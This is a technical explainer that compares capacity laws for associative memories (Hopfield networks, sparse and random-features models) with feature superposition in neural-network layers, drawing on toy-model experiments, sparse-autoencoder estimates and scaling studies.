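An associative memory can correct its errors by updating its state many times, whereas the next layer of a neural network usually gets only one reading of each feature. *Sparse coding generates efficient representations for autoassociative memories*, by Zhao, Yun and colleagues, gives an example in which a network started near a stored image code and settled in fewer than ten updates. It ended closer to the code, though crosstalk kept it from matching exactly.

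In the layer with 2,500 dimensions and 10,000 features, 100 of them active, a single reading misses two or three of the active features and adds about 11 false ones. A decoder could improve on this with a second reading. It would add up the directions of all the features it found, subtract the sum from the activation vector and read what remains. The remainder contains only about 14 directions, one for each error, so the standard deviation of the crosstalk falls from 0.2 to about 0.075.

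In this second reading, a missed feature gives about +1, a false one about −1 and the rest about 0. The false features happened to resemble the activation vector, which shifts these values by less than 0.1. Thresholds at +½ and −½ are then more than five standard deviations from these values, so the corrected answer will usually have no errors. A single reading needs 5,400 dimensions to do about as well, so one round of correction roughly halves the number of dimensions needed on typical inputs at this sparsity.

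Decoding all the features together saves more on worst-case inputs, where it replaces the k² of a linear readout with k. But which combinations of active features are worst depends on the directions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for any set of active features fixed before the directions are drawn, a single reading with about (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) dimensions gets every value right to within ε, except with probability δ. This also holds for features with any values between −1 and 1.

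Neural networks have some ways to imitate a memory's updates. The nonlinearity after each reading removes small errors before they reach the next layer. Vompa's *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes one published construction for computing with superposed features that alternates a computing layer with an error-correcting layer, and another that applies a threshold after every stage. It also cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding. If a trained model does this, a probe that reads one layer once will underestimate what the model can recover.

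But more updates do not always improve recall. In a balanced Hopfield network, feedback causes recall to collapse at 0.138 patterns per neuron. The decoder above avoids this collapse because it keeps the original activation vector and checks each answer against it, whereas a Hopfield network overwrites its cue.

### Given patterns and learned directions

The theory of associative memory usually assumes random patterns. Training can instead arrange feature directions so that they overlap less, but the earlier bound on total overlap means that this reduces crosstalk only slightly when features occur independently. The best arrangement removes a fraction d/m of the average squared overlap. With 10,000 features, a layer with 2,000 dimensions and the best arrangement could therefore have the same crosstalk as a layer with 2,500 dimensions and random directions. At 100 features per dimension, the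 reduction is only about 1%.

A network can also learn readout vectors, or probes, that differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. If the probe for "cat" is perpendicular to the direction of "happy", it reads "cat" without interference from "happy", but it has to be longer to respond as strongly to "cat". For two directions with an overlap of ½, it is 15% longer, which amplifies the crosstalk from other features by 15%. No probe can be perpendicular to all the other directions when there are many more features than dimensions.

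The nearly k² scaling for worst-case inputs holds for every choice of directions and probes, so learning can't change it. Li and colleagues leave open the exact threshold for typical inputs when the directions are learned or correlated.

Patterns can also be recoded before they are stored. Natural images resemble one another, so storing them directly produces a lot of crosstalk. The usual remedy, a linear transformation, removes the correlations between pairs of pixels but leaves more complicated regularities. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a sparse code with 1,024 elements for images of 256 pixels and stored the codes. Because the elements compete to represent each image, the codes of different images overlapped less than the images did.

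### Unequal strengths

The matched laws assume that every active feature has a value of 1. If the values xⱼ vary, the crosstalk variance becomes Σ xⱼ²/d, and a feature with value x must be distinguishable from this noise. So k in the laws becomes Σ xⱼ²/x², which is different for each feature.

Suppose 10 of 100 active features have strength 1 and the other 90 have strength 0.2. The squares of the strengths add up to 13.6. For a strong feature, the layer behaves as if about 14 features were active, and for a weak one, as if 340 were. A layer that is more than large enough for its strong features may therefore lose most of its weak ones. The law keeps the same form, but a single count of features can hide this difference between strong and weak features.

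Correction in stages is more useful in this case. Once a decoder has found the 10 strong features and subtracted them, the squares of the remaining strengths add up to 3.6, and a weak feature faces interference equivalent to 90 active features of its own strength instead of 340. Vompa found that stepwise subtraction works best on language models, whose feature strengths fall off steeply, and has less of an advantage on image models, whose strengths are more even.

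Differences in how often features are active matter less, because crosstalk depends on how many features are active at once, not on which ones, and a rarer feature needs only a slightly higher threshold.

### Features that occur together, and correlated patterns

The laws also assume that features are active independently. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. In the layer with 2,500 dimensions and a threshold of 0.61, an overlap of 0.3 raises both readings from 1 to 1.3 when both features are active, and the chance of missing a given one falls from 2.6% to 0.03%. But in a text about Christmas in July, the inactive "December" feature has a reading of 0.3, and the chance of a false activation rises from 0.1% to 6%. The overlap therefore reduces errors overall if such texts are rare enough.

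Correlated patterns benefit a memory less if its task is to tell them apart. Kang and Toyoizumi (2023), in *A Hopfield-like network with complementary encodings of memories*, calculated the loss for balanced patterns that are variations on shared concepts. Each concept is a random pattern, and each stored example agrees with its concept at a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the neurons. An example therefore has correlation c with its concept and c² with another example of the same concept.

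When the network is in one example, every other example of that concept has an overlap of c² with the state and pushes each neuron towards its own value, which on average is c times the concept's value. With s examples, this crosstalk adds up to a push of about sc³ towards the concept, compared with a signal of 1. At neurons where the example differs from its concept, the push opposes the signal and overwhelms it once sc³ approaches 1.

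Kang and Toyoizumi's full calculation, which includes feedback, puts the limit at about 1/(3c³) examples per concept when there are few concepts. That is about 330 examples for c = 0.1 and 5 for c = 0.4. This limit doesn't depend on the number of neurons, N, because random overlaps shrink as the network grows but an overlap of c² doesn't. Without correlation, the limit would be proportional to N. If the examples are spread over many concepts, the limit is again a fixed number of patterns per neuron.

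When a network stores more examples of a concept than it can recall individually, it can start to recall the concept they share, although no one stored it. The next section covers this kind of learning from shared structure.

The same network can keep the examples apart if it also stores a sparse, uncorrelated code for each one. Kang and Toyoizumi store both codes in one set of weights. The network recalls the sparse code when the threshold is high, and the balanced pattern or its concept when it is low. The sparse codes have a much higher capacity, but making them sparser helps only up to a point, because the balanced patterns in the same weights add crosstalk that doesn't shrink with f. With the balanced patterns at the strength used in most of their simulations, the best coding level was about 0.016.

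When a network recalls several patterns at once, correlation between the patterns affects which ones appear together. *Parallel retrieval of correlated patterns* (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2012) combines correlation with blank entries in the patterns. The network's output ranged from a steep hierarchy of patterns to equal recall of several.

In the matched laws, correlated patterns correspond to feature directions with a fixed overlap. Adding dimensions doesn't reduce this overlap, so a layer with such directions has the same problem as a memory with correlated patterns. Training can avoid the problem by moving the directions apart, but it may leave them overlapping if the features usually occur together. Shi and colleagues describe toy models that do either, depending on the data and the training objective. Features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little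 interference, while features that often occur together may end up in clusters.

### Sudden and gradual failure

A balanced Hopfield network recalls its patterns with an overlap of 0.97 just below its capacity, but fails to recall them just above it. Kang and Toyoizumi found the same kind of sudden drop for sparse and for correlated patterns. A single feature readout has no feedback, so its accuracy doesn't drop suddenly. If we double the number of features in the layer with 2,500 dimensions from 10,000 to 20,000, keep 1% of them active, and raise the threshold to 0.75, the readout misses 19% of the active features instead of 2.6%. It also adds one false feature for every two or three active ones, instead of one for every nine. Much of the information remains despite these added errors.

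Training with squared error makes the decline even more gradual, because it can give up some features to protect others. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Scherlis and colleagues of a simplified toy model with a quadratic objective. In that model, the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. Sharing is worthwhile only if the features' values have heavier tails than a bell curve. On/off features meet this condition if they are active less than about 21% of the time.

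A single feature can still appear or disappear abruptly, as in the toy models with two features and one dimension. But if features differ in importance, they do this at different points, and the total number of features changes smoothly. In an associative memory, every pattern contributes equally to the weights, so all of them fail at about the same load.

The contrast depends partly on the network and the criterion. Memories with very few random connections per neuron have little feedback, and their recall declines gradually towards chance as the load rises. But feature readouts have a sharp limit if we require every answer to be right. Li and colleagues simulated several kinds of units that combine two or three features, with 1,024 features active out of about a trillion. Every answer was right in at most 3.8% of runs with 10% fewer dimensions than the predicted limit, and in 83% to 98%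 of runs with 20% more, depending on the kind of unit.

A limit based on the average error can differ greatly from the limit for a typical run. In one calculation, the layer had 50% more dimensions than it needed for typical success, and units tested every pair of 1,024⁶⁴ features. All 4,096 simulated runs were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors per run was about 3 × 10¹⁹. The expected number is so high because, very rarely, one active feature has an unusually high reading, and a huge number of the pairs that include it fail together. Gardner averaged the logarithm of the volume to avoid a similar problem. Squared error is also an average, so a limit derived from it may differ from the load at which a typical input produces errors.

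## What happens when stored patterns are built from shared features?

A Hopfield network that stores too many variations on one concept can start to recall the concept itself instead of the variations. Something similar happens when the stored patterns combine features from a common set. The model that shows this includes both subjects of the comparison, since features generate the patterns and an associative memory stores them.

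### The random-features model

The random-features Hopfield model starts with D features. Each is a random list of N values, +1 or −1, one per neuron. To make a pattern, we multiply the features by coefficients, add them up, and keep only the sign at each neuron:

ξᵢ = sign(Σ cₖ fₖᵢ), summed over the features k.

The network stores P such patterns with the ordinary Hebbian rule, without using the features or the coefficients directly. *Mean-field message-passing equations in the Hopfield model and its generalizations* (Mézard, 2016) studied a precursor to this model and found that its equations describe a network with an extra hidden layer for the features.

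Before we take the sign, a pattern is like the activation vector of a layer with N dimensions and D features. The number of nonzero coefficients, L, corresponds to the number of active features, k. If L = 3 and the coefficients are +1 or −1, each neuron takes the majority value of three signs, and the pattern again has an overlap of ½ with each of its features (or −½ if the feature's coefficient is −1).

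The model has two loads, the number of patterns per neuron (P/N) and the number of features per neuron (D/N). The patterns are strongly correlated when D/N is small, but when D/N is very large they have so little in common that the model behaves like an ordinary Hopfield network.

### From patterns to features

*Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, by Negri, Lauditi and colleagues, used the replica method to calculate what the network recalls at each combination of the two loads. In their version, every feature contributes to every pattern, with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution.

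At low P/N, the network is in a storage phase, where it recalls individual patterns. The maximum P/N for this phase is the usual 0.138 when D/N is very large. It falls to zero as D/N does, because the patterns become more correlated and interfere with each other more. For example, with 1,000 neurons and 30 features, the overlap between two patterns typically has a magnitude of about 0.12, compared with 0.03 for independent patterns.

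Above the limit, the network settles into states that resemble neither the patterns nor the features. But if D/N is below 0.138, the features themselves suddenly become attractors once P/N is high enough. Negri and colleagues call this the learning transition. In an ordinary Hopfield network, storing more patterns beyond the limit would only make things worse.

To see why more patterns help, suppose the network is in the state of one feature, again with L = 3. About 3P/D of the patterns contain that feature. Each has an overlap of ½ with the state, so it pushes every neuron towards the pattern's own value with strength ½. Because the pattern overlaps the feature by ½, the average push towards the feature is ½ × ½ = ¼. These pushes add up, so the signal is 3P/(4D), which is proportional to P. The patterns also push towards their other features, but these pushes are in random directions and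 partly cancel, so this part of the crosstalk grows only as √P.

Another part of the crosstalk grows as fast as the signal. The other D − 1 features have small accidental overlaps with the state, and adding patterns strengthens those features too. For the patterns of Negri and colleagues, the same calculation gives

relative crosstalk variance = D/N + (π/2)(D/P) + (π²/4)(D/N)(D/P).

With N = 1,000 neurons and D = 30 features, this is 0.52 for 100 patterns, 0.16 for 370 and 0.05 for 3,000, but it cannot fall below 0.03. That minimum, D/N, is the crosstalk of an ordinary Hopfield network that stores the D features directly. As the number of patterns P grows, the weights become proportional to those of such a network, which is why the limit on D/N is the usual 0.138.

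The full theory includes feedback. Solving its equations for the load at which a feature first becomes an attractor gives:

| Features per neuron, D/N | Patterns per neuron needed | Patterns per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 0.138 | no finite number | no finite number |

So if features are few, about ten examples per feature are enough. Close to the limit, the number needed grows without bound.

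Negri and colleagues tested the theory by starting networks at a feature, updating them until the state stopped changing, and measuring the overlap with that feature. At D/N = 0.03, the results agreed very well with the predicted jump. For the storage phase, they ran the same test from stored patterns in networks of 2,000 neurons, with 25 samples at each pair of loads. These networks stored slightly more than predicted, but the difference shrank in larger networks. The storage calculation gives a small negative entropy, which is impossible for a system with a finite number of states, so its assumption of replica symmetry can't be exactly right in the storage phase.

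### Combinations the network has never seen

*Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (Kalaj, Lauditi et al., 2024) studied patterns with only a small number L of active features, each with a coefficient of +1 or −1. The learning transition still occurs, at a load that hardly depends on L. This is probably because patterns with more active features contain a given feature more often but resemble it less, and the two effects almost cancel in the signal calculation. The signal is 0.75P/D for L = 3, 0.70P/D for L = 5 and 0.64P/D when L is large.

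They then followed the stored patterns beyond this transition, in simulations with 32,000 neurons averaged over 40 samples. As expected, the stored patterns were fixed points at low loads but not at higher loads. At still higher loads, after the network had learned the features, they became fixed points again. Unstored combinations of the same features became fixed points at about the same load.

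In the paper, "generalisation" means that a network started exactly in an unseen combination of features stays in it or very close to it. This is a modest criterion, because the network doesn't have to repair a damaged version of the combination or identify its features.

The unseen combinations are stable because mixtures of stored patterns are among the unwanted fixed points of Hopfield networks. When the features act as the stored patterns, these mixtures are the combinations that new data would contain. Suppose the network is in the majority state of three features. Each feature has an overlap of ½ with the state, so it pushes each neuron with strength ½ towards the feature's value for that neuron. The total push is 1.5 where all three features agree and ½ where they split two to one. In both cases the push is towards the majority, so the state holds unless the crosstalk is too strong.

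An even number of features doesn't work. Two features disagree at about half of the neurons, where their pushes cancel and leave only crosstalk.

A mixture tolerates less crosstalk than a single feature, whose signal is 1 at every neuron. At the most evenly split neurons, the signal is 0.5 for three features, 0.375 for five and 0.31 for seven. Larger combinations therefore need fewer features in total and more examples. Solving the equations of Kalaj and colleagues gives:

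| Features in the combination | Highest possible D/N | Patterns per neuron needed at D/N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 9 |

For 10,000 neurons and 100 features, the middle rows imply that about 5,200 training patterns are enough to make combinations of three features stable. There are 1.3 million such combinations, counting the different signs, so the training set contains fewer than one in 200 of them. An ordinary network of this size stores 1,380 independent patterns. The network trained on combinations has many more stable patterns, but its weights don't hold more information, because the 100 features determine all the combinations.

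These equations assume that the training patterns contain every feature, as in the earlier paper, because the sparse case is much harder to solve. Their predictions still agreed well with the simulations, which used sparse patterns. Kalaj and colleagues did not expect this agreement and have no explanation for it.

For large networks that store independent patterns directly, *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (Gayrard, 2025) proves that a mixture of any fixed odd number of patterns is almost surely an exact fixed point if the number of stored patterns is below a constant times N/ln N. The logarithm appears, as before, because the proof allows no wrong neurons. The number of mixtures of n patterns grows as the n-th power of the number of stored patterns.

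The proof also covers some unequal mixtures. In one, the state has an overlap of ½ with two patterns and ¼ with three others. The state matches the first two patterns where they agree and the majority of the other three elsewhere. A binary network can therefore hold features at different strengths, but only at certain fixed strengths.

### Features as attractors and features in a layer

The number of features that can be attractors follows a different law from the number of patterns a network can store. For single features, the limit is 0.138N, provided there are enough examples. For combinations, the weakest signal is about 0.8/√L, and its square must be well above the crosstalk variance of D/N, so D can be at most proportional to N/L. In the table, the highest D/N is between 0.08/L and 0.09/L for all three sizes of combination.

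Kalaj and colleagues confirmed how this limit scales. For each of several network sizes, they found the largest number of features at which unseen combinations kept an overlap above 0.9. This number grew in proportion to N when L was fixed, but only as √N when every combination used all the features (L = D), as a limit on the product LD predicts.

This is far below the number of features that a layer can represent. In a network of 1,000 neurons, combinations of three features can be attractors only if there are at most about 30 features. There can be far more if we know the features and only want to read which three are present in a given pattern. Each of those three has an overlap of about ½ in magnitude with the pattern, while any other feature has an accidental overlap with a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold of ¼ is nearly eight standard deviations from zero, so a false activation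 would be extremely unlikely even with a billion features.

The same pattern therefore allows a billion features by one criterion and 30 by the other. The limits differ because a readout applied to the pattern picks up crosstalk only from the three features present, while recall uses Hebbian weights that always contain all D features. As a result, every feature disturbs every neuron during recall, even if it is absent from the pattern. Having few active features doesn't reduce this disturbance, and having more weakens the signal.

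The learned features are not in superposition in the sense used for neural network layers, because there are always fewer of them than neurons. The model can also generate patterns from many more features than neurons, but then the features can't become attractors, however many patterns the network stores.

Both papers use balanced feature vectors. Sparse feature vectors might raise the limit of 0.138, as sparse patterns do. The calculation would need a different learning rule and threshold, and neither paper includes it.

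Starting a network in the learning phase from random states also doesn't reveal its features, because it almost always ends in a state unrelated to any of them. Kalaj and colleagues know of no way to find the features without some prior information about them. Sparse autoencoders are similarly used to find unknown feature directions in a language model, but they work from the activation vectors and don't need the features to be attractors.

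### Weights that learn

The Hebbian rule adds up the patterns once, without the repeated error correction used in training a neural network. *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a rule that makes many small corrections. At each step, the network starts from a random state and runs until it reaches a fixed point. The rule then weakens that fixed point and strengthens a randomly chosen stored pattern by the same amount.

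In a network of 1,000 neurons with 500 patterns and 100 features, the Hebbian rule could not make the features stable. This agrees with the table for single features, which shows that about 4,100 patterns are needed. The new rule made the features stable with the 500 patterns, and the network could recover them from badly damaged versions. The rule received only the patterns, so it must have extracted the features from the correlations between them.

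In *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings*, D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues (2025) instead trained each neuron to predict its own value in every stored pattern from the values of the other neurons. Early in training, this is equivalent to the Hebbian rule. Later it increasingly favours the patterns with the smallest margins, and so approaches the best weights in Gardner's sense. With three active features per pattern, training enlarged the respective regions where stored patterns, features and unseen combinations of features are stable. In part of the diagram, all three were stable at once.

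The trained network could also store more than two patterns per neuron. Gardner's bound allows this because the patterns aren't independent.

The results were less clear-cut on real data. After training on enough small binary images of handwritten digits, the network of D'Amico and colleagues moved from stored and new images alike to fixed points that had an overlap of about 0.85 with the starting image. These fixed points looked like good versions of the digits. For two protein families, the fixed points matched both stored and new sequences at only 55% to 60% of positions. This is more than two natural sequences from the same family typically share, but far too little to count as recall.

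Trained weights make the model more like a layer of a neural network, but its neurons are still binary and it still has to hold a state through feedback. It also has no hidden units that could represent the features separately from the data. D'Amico and colleagues consider it unclear whether adding hidden units would change how the transition to generalisation happens.

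## Do trained toy models hold as many features as the laws predict?

The matched law predicts that the number of features per dimension rises as 1/(2p ln(1/p)) as the activation probability p falls. This gives about 2 features per dimension at p = 0.1, 11 at p = 0.01 and 72 at p = 0.001. Toy models are a good place to check this because the experimenter generates the features and so knows how many there are and how often each is active. The experiments so far had other aims, but several vary the relevant quantities.

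### Plateaus at simple shapes

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The models packed more features into each dimension as the features became rarer, and doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. Both results fit the law, in which the number of features is proportional to d at a fixed p. Elhage and colleagues also took a bound from compressed sensing, under which the number of dimensions must be at least of the order of mp ln(1/p). This bound has the same form as the law, but its constant is unknown, and it gives only an upper limit on the number of features a model can learn.

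The number of features per dimension rose in steps, however. The models stayed at one feature per dimension, and then at two over a wide range of sparsity, whereas the law passes through two at p ≈ 0.12 and keeps rising. Individual features also showed plateaus, with the share of a dimension that each feature had to itself clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. These values correspond, in order, to features arranged as a tetrahedron, a triangle, an opposed pair, a pentagon and a square antiprism, which fits eight features into three dimensions.

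No law for random patterns predicts such plateaus, because random directions have no preferred arrangement. With twice as many features as dimensions, opposed pairs have the lowest total squared overlap possible for unit vectors, but other arrangements can reach the same minimum. Opposed pairs help because each feature's crosstalk comes from a single partner and is always negative, so the ReLU removes it unless both features are active.

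*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explained the shapes and tested the explanation on 3,200 training runs, each with 1,024 features. The runs covered 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 levels of sparsity, from features that were always active to p = 0.01, with two runs for each combination. In nearly all runs, the features' shares added up to about the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible.

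If the sum reaches this maximum exactly, the features provably divide into groups that occupy perpendicular parts of the space, with the directions within each group evenly spread. Features in different groups therefore don't interfere. If a group has eight equally long vectors in three dimensions, each has a share of 3/8.

This sum doesn't show how many features a model holds, but the sweep helps show where the laws might apply. The sums fell slightly short at high sparsity, where some features spread across several groups. So the shapes become less regular in the same regime where the laws assume many small, random overlaps.

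### All 160 features in 20 dimensions

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions, using one, two, four or eight features per dimension and seven levels of sparsity. Bal ran each combination three times.

The first results at one feature per dimension were wrong because the models had not finished training. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, features do not need to share dimensions, yet about 8% of them appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05 and 82% at p = 0.01. Rare features appear in few training examples, so 1,500 training steps were too few to learn them. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Any test of the law at small p has to rule out unfinished training, which can look like superposition.

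The most extreme model had 160 features, each active 1% of the time. By Bal's measure, every feature had a share of about 0.08, and he would normally count a feature with a share below 0.1 as dropped. But the feature vectors had an average squared length of 1.40, so the model had kept all 160. Their shares were low because each vector overlapped slightly with very many others.

The threshold was unsuitable here because 160 features in 20 dimensions can't have an average share above 0.125. Bal's formula also omits a normalisation from the original definition, and including it would raise the share to about 0.11. The same omission affects his counts at lower sparsity. In one set of models, he counted all 80 features as having their own dimension, although there were only 20. He notes elsewhere in the paper that the formula can give a share of 1 to a feature with a vanishingly short vector,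 so these counts probably include features the models had dropped.

The extreme model did use its features. Its squared error was 0.136 per input, compared with 0.53 for a model that always outputs zero and 0.47 for one that gives 20 features their own dimensions and ignores the rest. But this result doesn't show where the limit is, because the law allows about 11 features per dimension at this sparsity and the model had only 8.

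A smaller model in the same paper was trained on 32 features of decreasing importance, with 8 dimensions and p = 0.05. It kept the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. That is 2.75 features per dimension, compared with the 3.3 predicted by the law.

### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing the law. They mostly used 10,000 equally important features with values between 0 and 2, and varied the model's number of dimensions and the average number of active features, k. In narrow models, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider models kept more features, until at a critical width they kept all of them.

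Narrow models drop features because of the trade-off described earlier between crosstalk and the fixed loss from leaving a feature out. When a model keeps r of the m features, each of them has a crosstalk error proportional to r, so their total error grows as r². If active features have an average value of 1 and variance σ², the total in the sparse limit is

r² · 2σ²p² ln(1/p)/d + (m − r) · p(1 + σ²).

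This is smallest at

r/d = (1 + σ²)/(4σ² p ln(1/p)),

as long as r is no larger than m. The model therefore keeps everything once d reaches a critical width proportional to k ln(m/k), as in the capacity limit of a sparse memory. When Guo and colleagues divided the measured widths by k ln(m/k), the transitions for different k lined up.

Below its critical width, a toy model drops only some of its features, and the fraction it keeps falls continuously from 1 as the width shrinks. By contrast, an overloaded balanced Hopfield network loses all its patterns at once.

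For values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the variance is 1/3 and the formula gives 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, twice the memory law. This factor of two is unreliable because the formula gets the effect of the variance wrong. It predicts that the critical width shrinks to zero as the values become more alike, but in the trained models the critical width was largest when all active features had the same value, which is the on/off case that the memory law describes. A numerical version of the theory reproduced the trend in the trained models.

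To check the assumption of random directions, they also trained a version of the model in which the directions stayed random and training could adjust only their common length and a common bias. Its error followed the same trend as the fully trained model's and bent in a similar way. Full training reduced the average squared overlap to its minimum, but this hardly matters when there are many features per dimension. In wider models, it also made large positive crosstalk rarer than a bell curve predicts, which helps because the ReLU removes only negative values. This advantage disappeared as the number of features per dimension grew.

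The critical width rose when some features were active more often than others, and the rarest features were the last to be represented. The critical width also rose when the number of active features varied more from input to input.

### Direction, logarithm and constant

These experiments contain five cases where we can count the features a model kept:

| Experiment | p | Dimensions | Features offered | Features kept | Kept per dimension | Law |
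|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Elhage and colleagues | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Bal | 0.05 | 8 | 32 | 22 | 2.75 | 3.3 |
| Bal | 0.01 | 20 | 160 | 160 | 8 | 11 |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.005 | 350 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 29 | 19 |

The counts clearly change in the direction the law predicts, and they are within a factor of two of its values. This agreement is closer than one might expect, since the law is for large layers and the first two models have only two dimensions. But in three of the five cases the model represented every feature in its input, so it might have been able to represent more. The features also differed in importance in the first three cases.

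The evidence for the logarithm comes mainly from Guo and colleagues. It is reasonable but not strong, because the logarithm changes slowly. With m = 10,000 features, raising k from 10 to 100 lowers ln(m/k) only from 6.9 to 4.6. Guo and colleagues also say that they looked only for the trend and did not locate the transitions precisely.

The constant remains untested, because keeping a feature is not the same as being able to read it. At p = 0.005, with 10,000 features and 50 active, the various limits are:

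| Criterion | Features per dimension | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold readout with few errors (corrected law) | 7.3 | 1,400 |
| Limiting law | 19 | 530 |
| Toy model keeps every feature | at least 29 | at most 350 |
| Best possible activation vectors, no errors | 33 | 310 |

The toy model seems to come close to the bound for the best possible activation vectors, but only by a much weaker criterion. A model trained on squared error keeps a feature as soon as even a poor estimate of it reduces the error. With 350 dimensions, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.43, while active features have values between 0 and 2. A threshold high enough that false activations are no more common than active features misses about 55% of the active ones. The same test misses about 25% of active on/off features in the 530 dimensions given by the limiting law.

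The memory law predicts how many features a readout can recover at a stated error rate as p varies, but none of these experiments measured that number. Ivanov and colleagues' 3,200 runs include models with 64 features per dimension at p = 0.01, well beyond the law's limit of 11, but they analyzed how features share the space.

The number of features kept also depends on how the model is trained. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, controlled this number with weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights during training. With strong weight decay, a model with 1,000 features kept roughly as many as it had dimensions. When they reversed the weight decay so that it pushed every feature's vector towards a length of 1, the model kept nearly all 1,000 features. The data were the same in both cases, so p alone can't determine the number.

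### Crosstalk and loss as width grows

Liu and colleagues mainly studied how the loss falls as a model gets wider. They trained toy models with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, with an average of one feature active per input. Feature frequencies followed an exponential, power-law or linear curve.

When a model kept only the most frequent features, its loss was close to the total contribution of the features it dropped. The loss then depended on how the feature frequencies were distributed, and it followed a power law in the model's width only if the frequencies also followed a power law.

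When the model kept all the features, its loss was roughly proportional to 1/d for all three curves, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The same crosstalk calculation as before explains this, since squared overlaps between directions average about 1/d and the squared error grows in proportion to them. This is good evidence for the law's crosstalk variance of pm/d, at least for its dependence on d.

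The dependence on the number of active features, k, is less clear. By the crosstalk calculation, the total loss should grow roughly as k², since each of the k active features receives noise from the others. Guo and colleagues found this growth in models that kept every feature. Liu and colleagues found a loss roughly proportional to k, but they tested only about one to seven active features, too few for the crosstalk's distribution to follow a bell curve.

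They also found that the loss falls faster than 1/d if feature frequencies fall steeply enough. The features with vectors longer than 1 had nearly the smallest overlaps possible, and their number grew as about d²/2, up to the total available. The remaining features overlapped more, and in that case they dominate the loss. The d²/2 count comes from a geometric limit on how many directions can all have equally small overlaps, and no capacity law for memories predicts it.

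Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activation vector into predictions. The average squared overlap of these directions fell roughly as 1/d. After they subtracted a constant for the loss that a wider model can't remove, the remaining loss fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

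The overlaps show that the token vectors are spread out, but any large set of random vectors would also have overlaps of 1/d. The loss is harder to interpret because wider language models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss due to limited depth may fall at a similar rate, which would leave the exponent close to 1. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but do not show what makes the loss fall in the network as a whole. They suggest testing whether interference predicts the change in loss when the feature statistics change.

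### Why language models give no direct test

Tokens are easy to count, but we don't know how many features a language model's middle layers have or how likely each is to be active. We would need to know both to test the law there.

The number of features estimated with a sparse autoencoder depends on the autoencoder's size. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million directions, of which about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million were active at least once in their sample. They describe their set of features as incomplete. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors, so the remaining variance, up to 35%, could contain features that the autoencoders missed.

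The logarithm makes such estimates almost useless for a test. With 300 active features, the limiting law requires about 4,900, 5,500 and 6,300 dimensions for the three counts. An elevenfold difference in the number of features changes the required width by less than 30%, so nearly any count would seem to fit. In the other direction, small errors become huge. A layer with 6,300 dimensions could hold about 11 million features if 300 are active at a time, but 74 million if 250 are. The number of active directions in an autoencoder depends partly on a sparsity penalty that the researchers choose. (Anthropic also did not publish the size of the model.)

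An autoencoder may give wrong activation probabilities even for features it has found. Bal trained autoencoders on a toy model with known features and checked whether the direction matched to each feature became active when that feature was present. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of 22 matched directions never became active when their feature was present. In a well-trained one, this was true of 2 of 22, because the matched direction pointed exactly the opposite way or belonged to an opposed pair. An estimate of p from such an autoencoder would treat these features as permanently inactive.

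Guo and colleagues cite one less direct approach, by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. When the width was below a critical value proportional to k ln(m/k), the loss stopped improving at a floor. This resembles the transition in the toy models, but k and m still have to be estimated. Guo and colleagues suggest instead using the measured transition and loss to infer how many features natural language has. That inference would assume the law, so it couldn't also test it.

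## Are facts and computations stored in weights a closer match?

An associative memory stores its patterns in its weights, whereas a layer's active features exist only while the network processes a given input. Stored patterns might therefore be more comparable to what a trained network keeps in its weights, such as the facts it can recall and the rules it uses to compute new features from old ones.

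### Keys and values in one matrix

A linear associative memory stores pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key stands for a question and the value for its answer. If the keys are cities and the values are countries, for example, the key for Paris should lead to the value for France. To store a pair in a matrix with d rows and d columns, we multiply every entry of the value uₖ by every entry of the key vₖ, which gives their outer product. The memory is the sum of these products over all n pairs:

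W = Σ uₖvₖᵀ.

To look up a key vᵢ of length 1, we multiply it by the matrix:

W vᵢ = uᵢ + Σ uₖ(vₖ·vᵢ), with the sum over all k ≠ i.

The first term is the right value and the sum is crosstalk. The memory then takes the scalar product of this result with each of the n values and returns the value with the highest score. If each key were its own value, W would contain the Hebbian weights of a Hopfield network, except on the diagonal.

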